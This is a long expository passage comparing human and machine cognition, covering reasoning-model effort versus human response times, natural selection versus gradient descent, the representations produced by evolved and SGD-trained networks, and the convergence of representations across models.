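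Later studies found the match in some tasks but not all. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for events in short stories. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two explanations were that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. After adjusting for the length of each problem, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. People also tended to make the same mistakes as the models. They chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. In tasks with invented words, however, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token counts and human response times.

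Similar problems, rather than similar limits, could explain much of the match between people and machines. Adding 27 and 35 digit by digit takes an extra step, carrying the 1, even for a machine with plenty of time. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that carrying slowed people reliably when sums were in digits but not when they were in words. The larger of the two models they tested used extra tokens in the same pattern.

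The match does not come simply from copying a style of reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by rewarding correct answers, with six models trained to imitate its written reasoning. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the imitators, which wrote about 2.4 times as much as before, regardless of the problem's difficulty. The same six models had averaged 0.53 before this training, so a good part of the match appears in models that work step by step without being trained on long reasoning.

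Token counts also measure effort only roughly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models' reasoning barely affected their answers to math questions. According to Hu and Wang, Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that a higher effort setting hardly changed a model's accuracy on five of six tasks.

A better test of the limits view is when a thinker gives up. The formula implies that a mind should stop when the likely benefit of more thought no longer justifies the effort. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the colored-grid puzzles by comparing attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures, whereas the models tended to write more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, since they typically made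 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually". Intuitive reasoning problems gave a similar result, but the contrast was less clear in a third task, on relations between objects.

One possible reason is that people who give up can do something else with their time, while a model rewarded only for correct answers loses nothing by continuing. The structure of the problems may therefore explain why the same ones are hard for people and models, while the difference in what they lose by continuing may explain why they stop at different points.

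### Choosing costs to fit the behavior

Critics of rational analysis complain that theorists invent an environment to fit the data. Here theorists could invent a penalty for each adjustment, since any number of adjustments is optimal under some penalty. In the bean jar example, the first adjustment reduces the error by 20 points, the second by 10, the third by 5 and the fourth by 2.5, so three adjustments are best if the penalty for each is between 2.5 and 5 points. If a person makes only two, a theorist can say the penalty must have been between 5 and 10. If the person makes none, the theorist can say it must have been above 20.

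One way around this is to change the cost and predict what will happen, as the anchoring experiments did. Another is to derive a strategy that nobody has observed yet. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that searched for the best way to choose between gambles when thinking takes time and effort. It found a strategy new to psychologists, in which a person checks only what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and accepts the first that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy for the kinds of choice where it was optimal.

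The method can also show that people fall short of the best possible performance. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and matched the best strategy on only about 55% of their steps. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how well people use their resources in general, and describe their approach as a "methodological device" rather than a complete theory of the mind. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it makes it less useful for predicting cognitive universals. To predict how an alien thinks, we would need to know how much time and other resources its thinking uses.

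With machines, engineers can control how heavily thinking is penalized. They could penalize a model for every token during training and see whether it learned to abandon hopeless puzzles sooner. If it did, and the puzzles and training method were unchanged, the penalty on thinking would be the cause.

### Where limits belong

Lieder and Griffiths count a mind's own resources as part of its environment. They quote Simon's remark that some of the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". Griffiths also treats limits as part of the problem human minds have to solve. On this reading, the limits view is a more detailed version of the problem view.

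It is more useful to separate the learner's limits from those of the task and the optimization process. If a person and a robot each have half a second to recognize a tiger, that deadline is part of the task environment, but how much each can compute in half a second depends on the brain or the chip. An engineer could make the robot's chip ten times faster without changing the tiger or the training method. Scarce data can belong to the task, if tigers are rare, or to the learner, if its life is short. A few limits belong to the optimization process, such as the small size of the genome through which natural selection acts. But limits on a mind's own speed, memory and communication belong to neither the process nor the task, so they are a separate possible source of cognitive universals.

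The learner's limits cannot produce a trait by themselves, though, because the formula, like rational analysis, takes the goal as given. A mind that did not care how many beans were in the jar would save the most effort by not guessing.

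## How far natural selection and gradient descent are the same process

The process that built a mind may explain why it cares about anything. Researchers have proved that natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent under certain conditions, even though selection tries blind changes and keeps those that happen to help, while gradient descent calculates which changes will help before making them. If the two processes were similar enough, we would expect trained networks to have some of the traits that selection produced in animals, even though the networks have no ancestors.

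### Trial and error as gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied one of the simplest ways to evolve a network. The procedure adds a small random number to every weight in a single network, undoes the change if the loss goes up, keeps it otherwise, and repeats. It never calculates a slope, but when the random changes are very small, the weights move on average in the direction of steepest descent, with random noise added.

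A network with one weight, *w*, shows why. Suppose that the loss is *w*²/2 and *w* is 1, so the loss falls if *w* falls. The mutations average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01. Half of them raise *w*, and the procedure undoes these. The other half lower it, by 0.008 on average. Counting both halves, the mean step is about −0.004. For any number of weights, the mean step in the downhill direction is

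*σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the mutations. A single step typically misses this mean by 0.006, which is more than the mean itself. Over many steps, though, the errors partly cancel while the downhill movement adds up. After 100 mutations, *w* should have fallen by about 0.4, give or take 0.06.

If *w* is 2, the slope is twice as steep, and ordinary gradient descent takes a step twice as long. Trial and error still moves by 0.004, because it depends only on whether a mutation helped and not on how much. The procedure matches ordinary gradient descent more closely if it sometimes keeps a harmful mutation, with a probability of e^(−*β* × increase in loss). The mean step is then

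−(*βσ*²/2) × slope

With *β* at 10, this is −0.0005 when *w* is 1 and −0.001 when *w* is 2.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. They averaged 1,000 runs of a network with 90 weights and 100 runs of a deeper one with 7,489. In both cases the average followed gradient descent closely, weight by weight. With much larger mutations, it no longer did.

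Training a single network by gradient descent doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because the network has no parents or rivals. It does resemble a population in which each new mutation either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a biological model of such a population, which assumes strong selection, rare mutations and one copy of each gene. In the version it analyzes, many random mutants of one parent compete and the best becomes the next parent. If the loss is smooth and not flat at that point, the best mutant comes to match the step SGD would take as the number of mutants grows without limit and the mutations shrink. This happens because, with enough random directions, one will be almost exactly the steepest.

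Real populations are less reliable. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of a forest fire that happens to kill the deer with a mutation for digesting grass better.

### The cost of blind variation

The number of random directions needed to find one close to the steepest can be enormous. With two weights, a random direction has a one-in-six chance of lying within 30 degrees of the steepest one. With three weights the chance is about one in 15, and with 100 less than one in 10^30. Kucharavy and colleagues consider even this accuracy unrealistic for more than 100 weights.

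A procedure that accepts any improvement needs less luck, but it slows down too. A mutation in a large network changes every weight a little, and nearly all of that movement is sideways to the slope. Suppose that the loss is half the sum of the squared weights, and that the network is at a distance of 1 from the best solution. If there are *N* weights, a mutation changes the loss by about

−*σz* + *Nσ*²/2

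where *z* is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is the movement along the slope, and the second is the harm from moving sideways. With one weight and *σ* at 0.01, the second term is 0.00005 and hardly matters. With 10,000 weights it is 0.5, while the first term rarely improves the loss by more than 0.02, so practically every mutation makes the network worse. For a fair share of mutations to help, *σ* has to shrink to about 1/*N*. The network then needs tens of thousands of trials to cover a distance that gradient descent can cover in a few steps. Calculating all 10,000 slopes, meanwhile, takes only a few times as much computation as measuring the loss once.

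Many real networks are easier to improve by mutation than this example suggests. They have far more weights than their task needs, so many different directions lead to acceptable solutions and much of the sideways movement does little harm. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits, using only 20 mutants per step. After 800 steps it was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The disadvantage of blind variation therefore depends on the number of directions that affect the score, which can be much smaller than the number of weights.

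### Slopes in evolutionary biology

Biologists have described evolution with slopes for decades. The starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970:

change in the average trait = covariance of relative fitness and trait + average change from parent to offspring

The second average gives more weight to parents with more offspring. Suppose half the birds in a population have 10 mm beaks and half have 12 mm beaks, and the short-beaked birds leave 0.8 times the average number of offspring and the long-beaked birds 1.2 times. If offspring match their parents, 60% of the next generation have long beaks, and the average rises from 11 mm to 11.2 mm. The covariance equals this 0.2 mm increase. If mutation also makes each chick's beak 0.1 mm shorter than its parent's, the second term is −0.1 mm and the average rises by 0.1 mm.

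Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, turns the first term into a step up a slope. For a single trait,

change in the average trait = variance of the trait × slope of log fitness

In the example, relative fitness rises by 0.2 for each extra millimeter and the variance is 1, so average beak length rises by 0.2 mm. If the beaks were 10.5 and 11.5 mm long and the slope were the same, the variance would be 0.25 and the average would rise by only 0.05 mm. The variance scales the change, as the step size does in gradient descent. With several traits, their covariances matter too, so a trait that brings no benefit can change because it tends to occur with a beneficial one.

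Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and many other methods in the same form. Each change is a slope, rescaled in some way, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. But Frank calls this law a way of dividing change into parts, not an "empirical hypothesis". The Price equation holds for any change in any average, so two processes both fitting it is weak evidence that they will produce similar minds. According to Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, the learning algorithm that evolution most resembles depends on the pattern of random fluctuations in selection, which nobody has measured directly.

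Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, asks a stricter question, which is whether a population could actually carry out a given optimizer. Grimmer imagines organisms that reproduce without sex and whose genes are continuous numbers, then follows one small lineage. The average of the lineage climbs the slope of log fitness, and its variance acts as the learning rate, which sets the step size. Because the lineage is a random sample of a larger population, its average also drifts. The amount of drift has to satisfy

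variance of the drift = variance of new mutations − change in the learning rate

If new mutations have a variance of 0.0001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.009, the drift must have a variance of 0.0011. With noise of the right size, SGD and several methods that also use the curvature of the loss faithfully simulate evolution.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, differs from natural selection because its momentum keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps even where the slope is zero, whereas a population without selection can only drift. In Grimmer's modified version, momentum can strengthen the effect of an existing slope but cannot move the weights without one.

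Even a faithful simulation covers only one lineage, so a single training run leaves out the competition between lineages. Grimmer recovers the whole population by combining many lineages and giving more weight to those with higher fitness.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Rudy Arthur (2026) defines selection broadly enough to include both natural selection in a population and SGD. His definition requires that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. SGD qualifies because weights change quickly where the slope is steep and slowly near a good solution. Arthur admits that the gradient biases the variation, compares this to selective breeding, and includes neural networks "mostly to stimulate ideas". Another problem with the definition is that weights change slowly wherever the loss is flat,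 even if it is high, so a state can last a long time without being any good.

Real organisms and training runs break some of the assumptions behind each proof.

| Result | Main assumptions | Where organisms differ | Where training often differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelam and colleagues | One network, tiny changes to every weight, a loss that does not vary by chance | A mutation usually alters one part of the DNA, and its effect can be large | Steps can be large, and each batch gives a slightly different loss |
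| Kucharavy and colleagues | Unlimited mutants, tiny steps, no mixing of parents | Populations are finite, and many species reproduce sexually | Large steps can help a network handle new data |
| Grimmer | No sex, blind mutation, fitness that does not depend on how common other types are | Many species reproduce sexually, and rivals affect fitness | Many runs use Adam, and most add no matching noise |

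### Differences that could affect particular traits

Gradient descent uses calculated slopes to adjust millions of weights at once, which favors abilities that need a lot of stored detail. But it works only where there is a slope to follow. Kucharavy and colleagues say that SGD cannot train "hard" attention, in which a network either uses a piece of input or ignores it entirely. Gradient descent also cannot add a memory to a network whose design has no way to carry information forward, no matter how much the task rewards remembering. Mutation can alter the layout of a brain as well as the strength of its connections, whereas in AI, engineers have had to make most of the changes to a network's layout.

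A population can also split. Suppose a loss has two equally good solutions, at *w* = −1 and *w* = 1, with a ridge between them at 0. If many independent runs start near the ridge, half may end up on each side. Their average is then close to 0, where the loss between the two solutions is highest, and describes none of the runs. Whitelam's result about averages is informative only while the runs stay close together. In living things, such a split can produce separate species, or lasting differences in temperament within a species. One training run produces one set of weights, so it cannot produce a population of Hawks and Doves, although a single network could learn to behave like each at different times. This difference between natural selection and gradient descent matters most for traits that depend on variety, such as rivalry between types.

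Besides creating a reason to want mates, sexual reproduction changes what selection favors. A gene appears in many bodies alongside different genes, so it spreads only if it does well in many combinations. A weight in a network always works with the same other weights, so gradient descent can fit them closely to each other. Sex may therefore favor abilities that still work when other parts of the mind vary. Engineers can create a similar pressure by switching off random parts of a network during training, which Kucharavy and colleagues say forces it to learn redundant features.

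Recombination can also bring together helpful mutations that arose in different individuals. Kucharavy and colleagues argue against recombination in their algorithm because the helpful mutations in their tests were about as unrelated in direction as random ones, and they saw no reason why a blend of two should help. But under the conditions of their own theorem, with small steps on a smooth surface, the effects of two mutations add up, so a descendant that inherits both in full should do better than one with either alone.

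Selection also gains much less information per round than most training does. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as coding information from the environment into DNA. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple estimate of the rate. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection picks one child in eight, which provides 3 bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. A naive estimate in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) puts the information in the human genome at 49 megabytes or more. At 3 bits per generation, selection would take about 130 million generations to gain 49 megabytes, or 392 million bits.

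The true rate is uncertain, partly because of sexual reproduction. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a summary of the debate, reports that with random mating and perfect selection, the gain can grow as the square root of the number of new beneficial mutations. According to an addendum to the earlier post, a simulation with recombination did not match the post's estimate of how much information a genome can maintain. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general bound on the gain per generation and found that selection uses differences in fitness most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many genes.

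By comparison, if a language model reads a batch of a million words and fails to predict 3 bits of information in each word, the batch can supply up to 3 million bits of correction in one step, although the network will retain only part of it. But this advantage comes from the training data as much as from gradient descent. A model that gets a single reward for a right or wrong final answer receives at most one bit per attempt. A low rate of information suits simple, general instincts better than detailed knowledge, so this difference is relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a small genome favored real friendship. The comparison would change if training corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime rather than to what it inherits.

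Each step in an animal's ancestry also had to produce something that could live and breed. Arthur illustrates this with a word game. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string of letters will do, but five if every stage must be a word: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Restricting the order of changes can also slow a search considerably. If someone guesses a 23-letter phrase once a second and keeps the correct letters, they need about a minute and a half on average when the letters can be found in any order, and nearly ten minutes when they must be found from left to right. If they kept no letters between guesses, they would need about 10^25 years.

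Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight, and it normally needs the loss to fall within a few steps. But training continues even when a network gives only wrong answers, and the network can become good at translation without having to keep itself running. An animal's ancestors needed some protection against injury and starvation at every stage. This is a reason to expect self-preservation to be older and more basic in animals than in machines, even if some machines acquire it.

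Finally, fitness can depend on what the rest of the population does. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury of 4, if a fraction *p* of the population plays Hawk, the average payoff is

1 − 2*p*²

Gradient ascent on average fitness would eliminate the Hawks, whereas natural selection keeps them at half the population. So selection among rivals does not always raise average fitness, and Grimmer's derivation excludes such cases by assumption. A score that depends on what rivals do can encourage rivalry. The hide-and-seek agents had such a score, but a model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text does not.

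### What a match in the limit allows us to infer

Natural selection and gradient descent can both find a behavior if each small step toward it raises the score. The proofs therefore undermine the simple argument that machines cannot share a trait with animals because gradient descent is not evolution.

But these proofs compare the processes on the same score, while animals are scored on surviving descendants and language models on errors in predicting text. Even if gradient descent matched natural selection exactly, we would still not know what goals a network would have after training to predict text.

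The match also weakens with time. Whitelam and colleagues found that it lasts longer when mutations are smaller, so with mutations of any fixed size the two processes can eventually diverge. When a problem has many good solutions, a small early difference may decide which one a process reaches. Friendship might therefore emerge from one process and not the other, because a species could instead keep exact track of who is related to whom. The prediction of memory is more secure when every good solution needs it, as in Nayebi's task with the light and the junction, because it follows from the task and would hold even if natural selection and gradient descent had nothing in common.

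## What happens when the task stays fixed and the optimizer changes

Several teams have used neural networks to approximate an experiment that nobody can run on animals, which is to change the optimization process that shaped them while keeping their task the same. Networks that learned the same task in different ways often behaved alike on it, but their internal organization sometimes differed greatly. There is some evidence that they also differed in how well they coped with later changes.

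### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where users bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the color of each pixel from its position. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated and combined the parents' networks to make the next generation. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

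In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared these three networks with others that SGD trained to draw the same pictures. They first rearranged the skull network into regular layers, which suit SGD better, without changing what it computed. They then took a network with the same layers but random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the color of every pixel. The skull it draws looks identical to the original network's.

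Since the input is only a position, the researchers could also picture how active each neuron is at every point. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two sides do not match until the final output.

One neuron is enough to make a picture symmetric. If *x* is the horizontal position, with 0 at the center, a neuron that computes 2e^(−*x*²) − 1 outputs 0.56 at both *x* = −0.5 and *x* = 0.5. If the rest of the network gets its horizontal position only from this neuron, the picture will be symmetric. Otherwise the network has to learn the left and right eyes separately.

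The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the SGD network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The results were similar for the butterfly and the apple. SGD encoded the butterfly's wings separately, and in the SGD apple, weights that changed the apple's size also altered the stem. In the bred apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side and affected nothing else.

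Kumar and colleagues call the SGD networks' organization a fractured entangled representation, because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several unconnected pieces (fractured), and features that should be independent affect each other (entangled). They suggest that large AI models may have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could mean either that it had a single method of adding or that it had seen more examples of each kind.

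Standard networks showed the same disorder as the SGD networks, so the SGD networks' unusual mix of neurons did not cause it. The disorder also remained when the researchers changed many weights together in random directions. But they judged the organization by eye, from only three pictures.

### Evolution with a fixed target

The networks' histories differed in more than the optimizer, so these results do not show that evolution produces orderly minds and gradient descent disorderly ones. On Picbreeder, people chose the parents, and people tend to like symmetry. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, well before anything that looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. The bred networks also started small and grew as mutations added neurons and connections, whereas SGD started with a finished design. When the researchers tried SGD on the skull network's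 original, irregular design, it got stuck in all three attempts.

Picbreeder's users also had no fixed target. If an egg mutated into something like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots. SGD, by contrast, was optimizing toward the skull from its first step. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tested the effect of a target by running Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human users and with the explicit goal of matching an existing Picbreeder image. Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley, report that the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. They take this as a hint of fracturing, though a larger network is not necessarily a disorganized one. They expect other evolutionary methods to produce disorganized networks too when the target is fixed.

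| | Fixed target | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Larger networks than the originals | Orderly networks, with people choosing the parents |
| SGD | Disorderly networks | No established method |

Without results for SGD with no fixed target, we cannot tell how much of the order on Picbreeder came from evolution. Kumar and colleagues think the absence of a target may matter more than the algorithm. They compare the skull's early symmetry to that of flatworms, which became the basis for many later animals. If they are right and engineers find a way to use gradient descent without a fixed goal, it might also produce orderly networks.

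### Networks found by guessing

Some networks learn to classify images without a real optimizer. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly set all of a network's weights at random until it labeled every training image correctly. This is practical only with very few images, since labeling 16 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 65,536 tries. On new images, the guessed networks did about as well as networks trained by SGD.

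This was surprising because the network had over 10,000 weights and, according to Chiang and colleagues' slides, could label every training image correctly while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Guessing does not favor good solutions over bad ones, so the good ones must take up much more of the space of possible weights. Chiang and colleagues call this the volume hypothesis.

The match with SGD was partly an artifact. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the original study had started SGD with weights so large that it practically stopped learning once it had the training images right. They tested networks that had learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images:

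- Guessed networks were right 82.8% of the time.
- SGD with the original starting weights was right 83.6% of the time.
- SGD with standard starting weights was right 96.3% of the time.

Chance accuracy was 50%, so most of the improvement over chance did not need SGD, though SGD added a good deal. SGD also did better with wider networks, while guessing did not. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, which suggests that the harm came from the network's design.

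A related study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Chris Mingard and colleagues, looked at networks that label every training image correctly. For each way such a network could label new images, it compared the probability of reaching that labeling through SGD with the probability of reaching it through random sampling. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and the same small set of solutions dominated both. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of a network's inductive bias. Peleg and Hein object that the study's estimates rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

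Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that guessing can work in principle even for large networks, although it would take far too long in practice. If a small network can explain the data, a large one can do the same computation in a vast number of ways, because it has many weights to spare. Suppose that the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and there are *n* training examples. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, a randomly chosen large network that fits the examples will very probably have an error rate of at most

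*wdWD* / *n*

Doubling the large network's width roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this limit. The limit depends on the size of the simplest available explanation, even though the guessing procedure does not select for simplicity.

The preference for simple functions comes from the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guessing no longer produced good solutions when the researchers replaced the usual design with one meant to have no such bias. Two minds could therefore generalize in similar ways because they share a design, even if different processes trained them.

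### Simplicity in genomes

Genomes also have a bias toward simple results. Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that random mutations produce simple, symmetric forms more often than complicated ones because simple forms take less information to specify. They found this pattern in protein complexes, the folded shapes of RNA and a model of gene regulation.

Suppose a butterfly's genome needs 20 binary digits to describe one wing and 5 to encode the instruction "copy this wing to the other side". A random genome has a 1 in 2^25 chance of producing a particular symmetric butterfly. An asymmetric butterfly needs 40 digits to describe its two different wings, so any particular one is about 33,000 times less likely. Symmetry would be common among mutants even if it didn't help them survive.

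In both genomes and networks, the bias toward simple solutions exists before any solution is scored. Finding this bias in both animals and machines is therefore weak evidence that natural selection and gradient descent work alike, because it may come from the systems they act on. The bias also does not guarantee a simple internal organization. For example, the network that SGD trained to draw the skull produced a symmetric image without computing it symmetrically.

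### Flat solutions

Natural selection and SGD may also both favor solutions that survive small changes. For example, a network's only weight, *w*, might move from 0 to 0.1. If the loss is 50*w*², it rises by 0.5. If the loss is 0.5*w*², which has a flatter minimum, it rises by only 0.005. SGD's random sampling constantly disturbs the weights, so SGD should tend to leave sharp minima like the first.

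Mutation can have a similar effect. Suppose one organism makes 10 copies of itself for every 6 that another makes, but mutations ruin 10% of the first one's copies and only 2% of the second's. The first leaves 9 working copies and the second 5.9. If mutations become ten times as frequent, only 35% of the first one's copies work, compared with 82% of the second's. The first then leaves 3.5 working copies and the second 4.9, so the slower organism now outcompetes the faster one.

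In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues ran contests between 12 pairs of digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In each pair, one program copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the other. The slower program won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough. The researchers called this effect "survival of the flattest".

Many researchers think flat minima also help networks handle new data, but there are counterexamples. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that flatness has more to do with redundancy. A network with two detectors for the same feature can lose one without much harm. If they are right, a network can be robust without being as economical as the bred skull, which reused one set of weights for both sides.

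### Evolving language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use an evolution strategy to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added small random numbers to each copy's weights, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model's weights toward the copies that scored above average and away from the others. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for much smaller networks.

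In one task, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The main comparison was with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses gradients to make a model's better answers more likely. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got different results.

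| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For both models, GRPO's score differed more between the two studies than it did from the other method's score within either study. So the way researchers set up an optimizer can matter more than whether it uses gradients. On three other sets of math problems, Abdi and colleagues found that the two methods scored within about four percentage points of each other.

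Similar scores did not require similar weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost unrelated direction. Most of this movement was a random walk through changes that barely affected the task. If *a* is the step size, *M* the number of weights, *T* the number of rounds and *N* the number of copies, the random walk should cover a distance of

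*a* × √(*MT*/*N*)

With a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies, this comes to about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Blends of the two trained models' weights, in various proportions, worked about as well as the originals. A large difference in weights is therefore not enough to show that two networks work differently, although the pictures of neurons did show such a difference in brains.

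Every model in these experiments had already been pretrained by gradient descent, so the experiments do not test whether evolution could build a language model from nothing. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that scored best, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation, although some of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Good solutions were common near large pretrained models but rare near small or untrained ones. Since even random guessing works after good pretraining, the success of an evolution strategy at that stage is little evidence of what natural selection could do alone.

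### Learning something new

Two minds that behave alike in a familiar setting may differ in a new one, which matters especially for motives such as honesty. Kumar and colleagues expect orderly networks to adapt more easily, because small changes to the bred skull network produce other plausible skulls, whereas small changes to the SGD network ruin the skull. The inference is reasonable, but they did not train either network to draw something new.

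Language models provide more direct evidence about whether old abilities survive new training. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, its score on an unrelated test of common sense eventually fell about 10% below its best. The decline continued after the model stopped improving at Countdown. With GRPO, the common-sense score stayed stable.

Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. After all four tasks, the evolution strategy had lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. The model's score on an instruction-following test started at 79.7%, and the evolution strategy raised it to 81.9% while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%. The evolution strategy also raised the model's chemistry score from 63% to about 69% before any training on chemistry.

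The random walk helps explain the forgetting, since the weights keep drifting even when performance on the task can't improve any further. By the formula, four times as many copies would halve the drift, so some of the forgetting may come from using only 30.

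## Whether separately trained networks converge, and what makes them

Most studies of whether two networks work alike compare their activity rather than their weights, because networks with very different weights can perform almost equally well. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, one for each neuron, called the layer's representation of the input. If separately trained networks come to represent the world in the same way, brains and alien minds might too, but that depends on what makes the networks' representations similar.

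### Measuring similarity

Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both treat the same items as similar. This works even when the networks have different numbers of neurons and so can't be matched neuron by neuron. To measure nearest-neighbor overlap, researchers find the *k* items closest to each item in each network, then calculate the share of these neighbors that the two networks have in common.

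Suppose that two networks each have a single neuron, which responds to five pictures as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Nearest neighbor in A | dog | cat | dog | truck | car |
| Activity in network B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Nearest neighbor in B | dog | cat | car | horse | car |

If *k* is 1, three of the five pictures (the cat, the dog and the truck) each have the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the overlap is 0.6. Each picture has four possible neighbors, so two unrelated networks would match on one picture in four on average. For *n* items, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1).

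The measure ignores distances. If network B's numbers were all 100 times as large, the overlap would still be 0.6. The most common measure that does use distances is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Its score would reflect that the horse and the car are 5 apart in network A, where the range is 10, but only 2 apart in network B, where the range is 12.

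### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The photographs and sentences used to train networks correspond to those shadows.

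The researchers first compared 78 vision models by their responses to photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, and more detailed captions improved the match.

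Even so, the overlap only reached 0.16, meaning the networks shared fewer than two neighbors in ten. This was still far above the chance level, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, with 10 neighbors for each of 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical reason for convergence. Suppose a network learns by judging whether two things occurred close together in time. Its best representation makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

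log(*P*(*a* given *b*) / *P*(*a*))

If gulls are present 2% of the time, but 40% of the time when there is a boat, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. Cameras and written descriptions would give the same ratio if both recorded every event without loss. A network trained on either would then learn the same similarities between things. Color gave some support for this idea. The researchers estimated how similar colors are from which ones occur together in images, and then separately from language, and both results roughly matched human color perception.

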